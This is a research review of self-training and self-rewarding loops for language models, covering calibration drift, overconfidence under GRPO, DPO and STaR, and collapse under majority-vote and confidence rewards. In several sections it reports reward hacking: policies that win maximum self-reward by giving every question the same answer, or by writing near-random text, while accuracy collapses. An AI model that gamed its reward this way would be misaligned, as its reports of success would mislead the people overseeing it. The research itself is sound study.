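The loop that Sumit and colleagues tested departs from these conditions in two ways. First, it trains the model on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model already gives that answer a higher probability, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model's distribution.

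An extreme case shows how repeated training on the same samples makes a model overconfident. Imagine 100 questions on which a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of A and 30% sure of B. It samples A on about 70 of them and B on about 30. If it trained on these samples until it had memorised them, it would be 100% confident on every question. But it would be right on only 58, made up of 49 of the 70 where it had sampled A and 9 of the 30 where it had sampled B. Two passes over the samples stop well short of memorisation, but they also push the model towards overconfidence.

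The second departure is top-p sampling, a common setting. At each step, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it. Training then raises that token's probability further, and no sampled alternatives push it back down. Only one token survived the cutoff at 73% of steps at the start of the experiment, and at 90% after five rounds. As the model becomes more confident, the sampler discards more of its alternatives, which makes the model more confident still.

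Sumit and colleagues ran the standard loop with three random seeds. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode off, answered the same 3,000 questions in every round, using at most 32 tokens per answer. After five rounds, they compared the final model with the original on 600 multiple-choice exam questions from outside the training pool. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the option letters.

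| Measure on the 600 test questions | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| Confidence ranking (AUROC) | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | calibrated | +0.049 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, and the change in AUROC could have been due to chance. But measured from a calibrated start, the final model was about 5 percentage points more confident than its accuracy warranted. Raw ECE rose by only 0.015 because the uncalibrated model was already so confident that its confidence had little room to rise. Over four rounds, the entropy of the answers the model generated for training fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats.

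The most confident answers also became less reliable. Of the 120 answers in the top fifth by confidence, 16 were wrong at the start and an average of 24 were wrong at the end. Someone who checked only the less confident answers would therefore have missed 50% more mistakes at the end than at the start. Rescaling can correct most of the overall drift in confidence, but it does not correct the wrong answers.

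The researchers changed one part of the loop at a time to find out what caused the sharpening. In the table below, "entropy kept per round" is the average factor by which entropy changed each round, so 1 means no sharpening.

| Version of the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p sampling | 3 | 0.795 | +0.049 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 1 | 0.856 | +0.026 |
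| One pass, top-p sampling | 3 | 0.944 | −0.017 |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 3 | 0.881 | −0.003 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 1.003 | −0.073 |

Training on each answer once preserved more entropy than exact sampling did. Because a single pass also means less training, the researchers added a control that used half the answers twice, for the same number of training steps. This control kept less entropy than the single pass, which suggests that repetition itself sharpens the text a model generates. The evidence that repetition causes overconfidence on the multiple-choice test is weaker, because the control's confidence there showed almost no drift on average. Training less was enough to remove the overconfidence, even with repeated answers.

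With one pass and exact sampling, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, although this was a single run. The same model ended up 7.3 percentage points underconfident on the multiple-choice test, so a model's confidence on one kind of question can shift while the entropy of its answers to another kind stays flat. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently makes it more confident, while giving more weight to tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. This explanation fits all of their runs, but they did not test it separately.

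### Adding selection, and an uncertain order of failure

This loop had no judge, but in one further run Sumit and colleagues added a simple form of self-judgment by keeping only the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident. The drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half, and the model kept less entropy per round, 0.830 against 0.881. Selecting confident answers seems to have made overconfidence worse, as one would expect if the model trains on its own lowest-entropy text. They treat this only as a warning because it comes from a single seed and a single selection rule. Other researchers have proved, in a theoretical setting, that filtering by confidence can prevent model collapse, so a defence against collapse might worsen overconfidence.

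The researchers originally hypothesized that calibration would deteriorate before accuracy, which would let developers use it as an early warning. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs and set a minimum effect of 0.02. The hypothesis held in one of three seeds. The other two were inconclusive because raw calibration changed by less than the minimum. Accuracy did not deteriorate in any run, so the experiment does not show which would fail first.

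Accuracy can change in some loops without a judge. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed repeated self-training in linear regression in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, where each new model fits fresh inputs labelled by the previous one. Every round removes some of the noise from the original data but also some of the real signal. When the signal is strong, the noise disappears faster than the signal at first, so error falls and later rises. The analysis does not cover language models or confidence, but it offers a reason why early improvement might not last.

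### Repeated revision without retraining

A model's confidence can also become less reliable when it repeatedly revises its answers without any further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two open models answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote feedback on its own answer, used the feedback to revise the answer, and repeated the process.

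The researchers report that ECE generally rose over successive revisions. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were correct less often than in the first. They attribute this to self-bias, the model's tendency to favour its own text. The weights stayed the same from round to round, so the zero-gradient argument and the two departures from it do not apply here. The cause must be in the model's input, which includes its earlier answers and feedback.

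The pattern varied with the model and the method. ECE tended to be lower when the models reasoned step by step, especially for Llama. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction before the revisions improved Llama's ECE but worsened that of the DeepSeek model, which had started out less well calibrated than Llama. Llama's accuracy fell as it revised its answers with basic prompts. In an overconfident model, a fall in accuracy raises ECE even if confidence stays the same, so the rising ECE does not by itself show that Llama became more confident. Llama's high-confidence answers became less accurate, which is more direct evidence that those confidence scores became less trustworthy.

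### Why maximum likelihood favours calibration

Language models first learn by predicting text from a large collection. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y) over that text, which is equivalent to maximising the text's likelihood. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, describe miscalibration as an easy improvement that training should not leave unmade. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to its answers on a group of two-option questions but gets only 60% right. Its average loss is

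−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, its loss would fall to 0.673. If it can easily learn this adjustment, it should already have done so during ordinary training.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general version. Take a set of answers to which the model assigns total probability q, and let f be their actual share of the training data. Multiply the model's probabilities for these answers by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss becomes

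loss(s) = loss(1) − f·log s + log(1 + (s − 1)·q)

Its slope at s = 1 is q − f, the size of the miscalibration. If q is greater than f, a slightly smaller s reduces the loss, and if q is smaller, a slightly larger s does. Training therefore tends to bring q and f together if the model can represent this kind of rescaling. Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to answers above a single probability threshold, so it does not guarantee a low ECE, which requires agreement at every level of confidence.

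The same formula explains why self-training does not correct a badly calibrated model. When the training answers are exact samples from the model, f equals q whether or not the answers are true. The slope is then zero, so training does not push the model to become less confident. The calibrating effect of maximum likelihood depends on data from outside the loop.

Experiments broadly support this account of ordinary training. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by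 step. The researchers suggest that a model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer in order to be calibrated, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

OpenAI published a similar result for GPT-4 in 2023. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after reinforcement learning.

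### What reward training adds

Training for reward has a different goal. Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, on which A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. If the policy answers A with probability q, then

average reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

average log-likelihood = 0.6·log q + 0.4·log(1 − q)

The log-likelihood is highest at q = 0.6, the actual frequency, while the reward keeps increasing until q = 1. A policy trained to maximise the reward would always answer A, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. This gives the most correct answers possible, but the policy's probabilities no longer indicate how often it is wrong.

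If the judge in a self-judging loop accepted B slightly more often than A, the same arithmetic would make the policy completely confident in B, which is right only 40% of the time.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument for rewards based on known answers. They show that a policy can achieve the highest average accuracy by putting all its probability on one correct response. They state that every optimal policy does this, but a policy that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn just as much. In either case, the objective does not reward uncertainty. They also argue that extreme confidence on training questions carries over to similar questions with different answers.

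The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, to solve mathematics problems. On questions from a 2024 competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but the part of ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Because the reward came from correct answers, mistakes in judging cannot explain the rise in overconfidence.

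### Preference training and a test of the theory

DPO is also a form of maximum likelihood, but it fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that the probability of each answer can therefore drift away from how often it is correct. The loss keeps falling as training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities.

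With β at 0.1, as in the 2024 self-rewarding loop, DPO assigns 99% probability to a preference only when the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of about 10²⁰. If annotators disagreed about a pair, their conflicting labels would keep the ratio from growing indefinitely. But a self-judging loop usually gives each pair a single label. With one label, the formula sets no finite limit on the ratio, though in practice training stops after a limited number of steps.

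Xie and colleagues make a related argument about GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older and widely used reinforcement learning method. Both methods raise the probability of answers that receive more reward than expected. Even a small advantage, if it persists over many updates, can bring an answer's probability close to 1.

To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers, including solutions the model had written and the researchers had checked. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks.

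| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration, in line with the theory. But expected calibration error (ECE) also fell with GRPO and DPO, so reward training does not always make calibration worse. Xie and colleagues attribute these reductions to higher accuracy, which moved closer to the model's existing confidence. The starting model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than that reward training damages it. The clearest harm came with DPO, which made the model's confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On GSM8K, AUROC fell from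 0.773 to 0.629 while accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8%.

These results also limit a second argument by Ma and colleagues. They show that if more confident answers tend to be correct, an update that improves accuracy also raises average confidence. They conclude that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. But they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating how confidence should change. Accuracy rises too, and if it rises faster than confidence, the gap between them narrows.

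### Is the method or the reward to blame?

Reinforcement learning can produce well-calibrated probabilities if the reward depends on them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so its expected reward was highest when it stated the true probability. PPO and a simpler method, RLOO, produced expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.038 and 0.040. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.292, with about the same accuracy.

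The difference came from one step in GRPO. After subtracting the average reward from each answer's reward, GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the forecasts range from 75% to 85%. Their rewards differ by at most 0.13 if the event happens, but by up to 0.51 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on a similar scale, so the penalty for overconfidence loses most of its extra weight. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, ECE fell to 0.036.

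This is evidence against the claim that policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, must produce overconfidence. But removing the division is not enough when the reward only distinguishes right from wrong. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics models using GRPO without the division. Accuracy rose during training, but confidence became worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. On problems from a 2025 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

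Their explanation uses the average log-probability per token as the measure of confidence. They show that GRPO's update, to a first approximation, increases the average lead of correct answers over wrong ones on this measure. AUROC depends only on how many pairs are in the right order. Suppose there are two pairs, and in each the correct answer leads the wrong one by 0.2. The ranking is perfect and the average lead is 0.2. If the leads change to 3 and −0.5, the average rises to 1.25, which GRPO's objective favours, but one of the two pairs is now in the wrong order.

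The proof shows that a better score on GRPO's objective does not guarantee better ranking, but not that ranking must get worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that in practice GRPO overfits easy questions and makes the model more confident in both right and wrong answers.

Bereket and Leskovec rewarded accurate forecasts, while the other GRPO experiments rewarded correct answers. Their results suggest that calibration depends heavily on whether the reward penalises misplaced confidence, which a judge's accept-or-reject verdict does not do. These experiments based their rewards on known answers or real outcomes, so they do not measure how much worse calibration becomes when the judge also makes mistakes. Rewards based on votes or on the model's own confidence raise further problems.

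### Learning only from successes

Some training loops fine-tune the model on its successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning. In STaR, a well-known example, the model writes solutions, a program compares their final answers with known ones, and the model trains on the solutions whose answers match. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this gives the model no examples from which to learn when to be uncertain. It trains on correct reasoning but never has to distinguish it from reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

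They measured confidence by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, before and after STaR.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.525 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
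| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.544 | 0.570 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.408 | 0.430 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.676 | 0.765 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.727 | 0.710 |

Only Qwen-3-4B had a large increase in ECE, and its confidence ranking also improved. Its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.364 to 0.099. These results do not show that training on successes generally ruins calibration, although Yeom and colleagues describe the cost as substantial. Their explanation of what the training data lacks is still plausible. When they kept the wrong attempts and trained the models to label them as wrong, all six models had a higher AUROC on MATH than with STaR.

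STaR uses known answers to decide which attempts succeeded. A self-judging loop would use the model's own verdicts instead, so it could count mistakes as successes. For example, a filter based on the judge in Zhou's main experiment would have produced a training set of mostly errors, with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

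## What happens when agreement or confidence is itself the reward?

A training loop that rewards agreement needs no judge. In TTRL, for example, the most common final answer among the model's samples is the pseudo-label, and samples that match it earn the reward. Training then makes that answer more common, whether or not it is correct.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built such a loop for mathematics. At each step, the policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The training method, RLOO, compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31. If 20 solutions reach the most common answer, each of them earns 0.39 more than that average and becomes more likely. Each of the other 12 earns 0.65 less and becomes less likely. The updated policy then votes on the next 16 problems, so the pseudo-labels change as the policy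 changes.

He and colleagues calculated where this leads for a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and suppose training includes the usual penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current policy. The policy that best satisfies one round's reward gives the majority answer a probability of

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) each round. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual updates cover only part of this distance, so the rise is slower. He et al. conclude that p approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong majority grows just as a right one does. The reward itself favours this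 increase in confidence, whereas plain retraining on a model's own answers can raise confidence as a side effect.

An even simpler way to earn the maximum reward is to give every question the same answer. If a policy always answers "12", every vote is unanimous and every sample earns 1, just as it would if the policy solved every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is therefore optimal under this reward, and they expect long training to lead to it when a fixed answer is easier to learn than mathematics.

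### Early success and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on recent competition problems from outside those collections. With 12,000 problems from MATH, or with 919 older problems from the AIME competition, vote training matched the best accuracy of training on true answers, roughly double the starting model's accuracy.

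The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 problems and is harder. Accuracy again rose at first about as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell. As it fell, the self-reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. The researchers read outputs from after the collapse and found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This is a severe hidden collapse, because the self-reward was near its highest when the answers had become useless.

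Accuracy collapsed on MATH too, once training went beyond two passes through the data, so the favourable result there depended on when the researchers stopped training.

He and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the number of samples per question. Some settings delayed the fall considerably, but nearly all deteriorated eventually. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

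### Rewarding confidence directly

A loop can also skip the vote and reward the model's confidence. Besides the average log-probability and negative entropy, a common choice is self-certainty. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, then averages over the answer:

r = (1/n) · Σ KL(U ‖ p at token t)

Here U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With a two-token vocabulary, an even split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61.

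He and colleagues compared five rewards, tuning the settings for each. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. The other three failed sooner. One was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has about 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short answers. The remaining two, average log-probability and negative entropy, do not favour short answers in this way. But they reward predictable text, and repetition is easy to predict, so the policies trained on them filled their answers with it.

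### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures of what can go wrong with such rewards. The simplest is reward noise, the average distance between the reward r that each of G samples received and the reward r* that it deserved:

noise = (1/G) · Σ |r − r*|

Suppose 60% of the samples give one wrong answer, 30% give the right one and 10% give another wrong one. The table compares majority voting with a frequency reward, which for each sample equals the share of samples that gave the same answer.

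| Answer | Share of samples | Deserved reward | Majority vote | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common, wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For majority voting, the noise is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. For the frequency reward, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the right answer had the 60% share instead, majority voting would have no noise and the frequency reward would have 0.34. The frequency reward would still be noisy because it would give right answers less than the full reward and wrong answers more than zero.

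Although the frequency reward is less noisy, it still favors the common wrong answer over the right one. The average reward in the table is 0.46, so the common wrong answer, at 0.6, earns more than average and the right one, at 0.3, earns less. GRPO usually then divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. This gives each sample of the common wrong answer an advantage of 0.78 under the frequency reward, compared with 0.82 under majority voting.

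The second measure, coupling, describes how closely the reward follows the policy's own preferences:

coupling = 1 − (1/G) · Σ |r − r̃|

where r̃ is the reward that a sample would get from the policy's own votes alone. With ordinary majority voting r and r̃ are the same, so coupling is always 1. It falls when the reward draws on something else, such as the votes of several models.

The third measure is skew. A loop can fail to reward a correct answer, which is a missed reward, or it can reward a wrong one, which is an undeserved reward. Then

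skew = (missed / undeserved) − accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

The last term is the ratio that random errors would produce if they affected right and wrong answers equally often. A negative skew means the loop is biased towards undeserved rewards.

Skew is most meaningful over a set of questions. In the example, majority voting has a skew of 0.3/0.6 − 0.3/0.7 = 0.07, and skew can never be negative on a single question with a wrong majority. If we add a second question that the policy always answers correctly, accuracy over the two is 0.65, so random errors would produce 1.86 missed rewards for each undeserved one. Majority voting still produces only 0.5, so the skew is −1.36.

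Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways to find out which kind of error does the most harm. More noise slowed learning and lowered the accuracy the model reached, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same level of noise, undeserved rewards did more damage than missed ones. They explain that a missed reward weakens the push towards a right answer, whereas an undeserved reward pushes the policy towards a wrong one. Closer coupling strengthened whatever the policy already preferred, so it helped when the majority was right and did harm when it was wrong.

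In real training loops on the same kind of problem, noise built up and increasingly took the form of undeserved rewards. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems with several rewards. The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy of a single answer | At least one of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
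| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Majority voting and self-certainty improved single answers but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in eight attempts. Sharpening would have this effect, because the model gives its preferred answer more reliably and loses some correct answers that it used to reach only occasionally. The frequency reward did worse than majority voting overall, despite being less noisy in cases like the example. The judge's reward left the model worse than it was before training.

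### Other models and subjects

Much of the positive evidence for using votes as rewards comes from Qwen models specialised in mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it extends to other models and subjects. They trained Qwen and Llama models on sets of 1,024 problems from mathematics, science or graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

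Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with majority voting, on both mathematics and science. The other models failed under long training. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, when it had begun to converge on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

That last result looks much worse than the slow decline He and colleagues saw with self-certainty, or the gain in the table above. Training length may explain the difference, since He and colleagues compared the five rewards over one pass through some 17,000 problems, while Rahman and colleagues made many passes over a much smaller set.

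Rahman and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of changing labels. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept the labels fixed throughout training. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. The Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. Wrong labels alone are therefore a poor explanation for the collapse of vote training, at least in Qwen. One important difference from a live vote is that the policy cannot match fixed labels by giving the same answer to every question.

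### Why wrong votes can still train a model well

The calculation by He and colleagues treats each question separately. But in training, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, one update combines the gradients from a whole batch of questions and changes weights that all of them share. In their measurements on Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

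A wrong vote then matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes. If 100 errors each push with a strength of 1, they add up to 100 when they all point the same way, but only to about 10 when their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The gradients from true answers share a direction, so their combined strength eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions. The combined strength of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of that number, so in a large enough batch the true answers outweigh them.

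Random errors in the reward illustrate this. If a loop flips each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, with probability ε, the expected reward is

(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·r

Training subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the constant ε. The expected update therefore keeps its direction, and only its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of rewards flipped, it has 60% of its original strength.

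Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the update that each of several rewards would produce from the same set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base answers. In the table, alignment is the estimated cosine between each reward's expected update and the update from true answers. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the reward's update points away from the true-answer update. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

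| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote for the answer with most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty alone | not applicable | 0.90 |

Flipping labels by length rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. Because these errors had something in common, they ruined the update at a rate that did no harm when the errors were random. Majority voting was aligned with the true answers, within the margin of error, on all five Qwen and Llama models tested. Confidence rewards fell short because they favour the same kind of answer on every question.

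In a short training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, vote training corrected some wrong majority answers. The model's most common answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a test set. After 20 steps of vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The model never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems. This is hard to reconcile with the view that vote training can only strengthen what the model already prefers on each question.

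The gradient comparison leaves out questions on which every sample was wrong, because training on true answers gives no update there. Vote training still rewards a wrong answer on those questions. On the questions the comparison did include, the votes gave few wrong rewards. Gradient agreement at each step also did not lead to equally good models. On all 500 test problems, training on true answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote from 0.747 to 0.845, while vote training raised it only to 0.772.

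Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps overlapped slightly and built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. Their 20 steps covered only about 5,100 questions, whereas the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO had seen 6,400 to 9,600 by the time its accuracy peaked. A policy that drifts towards one answer for every question would make very similar errors, which a large batch cannot cancel. So the two results may describe an early and a late stage of the same process, though nobody has measured the gradients through a full collapse.

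### What the theoretical guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that a loop whose reward is the log-probability of the answer becomes steadily more reliable over repeated rounds, even from a poor start, but its definition of reliability doesn't consider whether the answer is correct. In the proof, the model fails on a question when it gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. This threshold matters in practice because a model below it can miss its most likely response when it always picks the most probable next token.

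The theory rates the starting model by a quantity called the policy condition number:

κ = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

A model that gives its top response a probability of 0.5 on every question has a κ of 2, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 responses has a κ of nearly 1,000. After a single round with n samples, the share of failures in the hardest cases is at least on the order of √(κ·log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate models. A starting model that spreads its probability widely therefore needs a very large sample to keep this share low. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the starting κ shrinks exponentially, and the bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

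With β at 1, each ideal round in the theory squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and after another round the first answer has 0.94. That answer is wrong, but the model meets the proof's definition of success at every stage.

The guarantees also assume that the model can represent the best policy for the objective, and that its top response to every question keeps a minimum probability and a minimum lead over the runner-up in every round. Because these last two conditions must hold in later rounds too, they assume part of the stability that the theory is meant to explain. A guarantee of accuracy would also require the assumption that the model's most likely responses are correct, which the loop cannot check.

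### Conditions that separate success from collapse

Training on majority votes tends to go well while most majority answers are right and the wrong ones have little in common. Several experiments show what keeps those conditions in place as training continues.

Surprisingly, training on fewer problems can be more stable. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable. With 512 or more, its self-reward rose while its accuracy fell. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held in all three random seeds. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of a test, the model soon gave the same answer to a problem every time, but accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 samples for a problem agree, each earns the average reward and the update is zero. Training on a small set soon reaches this point and effectively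 stops, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement. This probably also explains why repeating a few problems did little harm, though Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a loop revisits the same questions.

Training on a small set of problems can improve a model even when most of the majority votes are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on two outside competitions had improved. They also trained the model on one problem at a time, using a confidence reward. For each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, training still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. But those were the same two problems that had turned from wrong to right when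 the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct. The test therefore shows that the effect can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Problem difficulty also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the collapse did not appear in three passes through the data. Choosing the problems with the most concentrated votes was enough, and this requires no known answers. When they instead took all the votes from the starting model and kept them fixed, training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with live votes, which suggests that updating the votes had added risk without much benefit.

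The starting model may matter most. When He and colleagues trained models on the same DAPO problems with majority voting, the rewards of the base Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all connection with the truth by step 40, and those of the base Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a version of the Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers. He and colleagues define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match the truth, so measuring the time to collapse requires known answers, although they say it does not.

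Rahman and colleagues also changed the starting model. Vote training on mathematics did not improve the standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. It did improve the base version after they fine-tuned that model on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems, and the gain was larger when they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help. They had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the success of vote training depended partly on outside checking done before it began.

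## How do factual and logical errors build up unseen?

An error persists in a self-judging loop when the judge accepts it, because training then makes the policy more likely to repeat the wrong answer in the next round. If the same model is also the judge, the weights it judges with now favour that answer too.

A simple calculation shows how this can look like progress. Suppose a loop keeps only accepted answers and trains until the policy gives them in the same proportions. For one question, let w be the probability of a wrong answer, a the rate at which the judge accepts it, and b the rate at which the judge accepts the correct answer. If the policy gives only these two answers, then after one round

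w_new = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b)

so each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by a/b. Imagine a question about the date of a minor battle. The policy gives the right year 60% of the time and otherwise gives the year of a more famous battle. The judge accepts the famous year 90% of the time and the right year 60% of the time.

| Round | Correct answers | Judge pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 72% |
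| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 78% |
| 3 | 31% | 81% |

The pass rate rises by 9 points while accuracy falls by almost half. The wrong year was the minority answer at the start, so a majority vote then would have rejected it. The judge's preferences stay fixed in this example. The change would be faster if training also taught the judge to favour the famous year.

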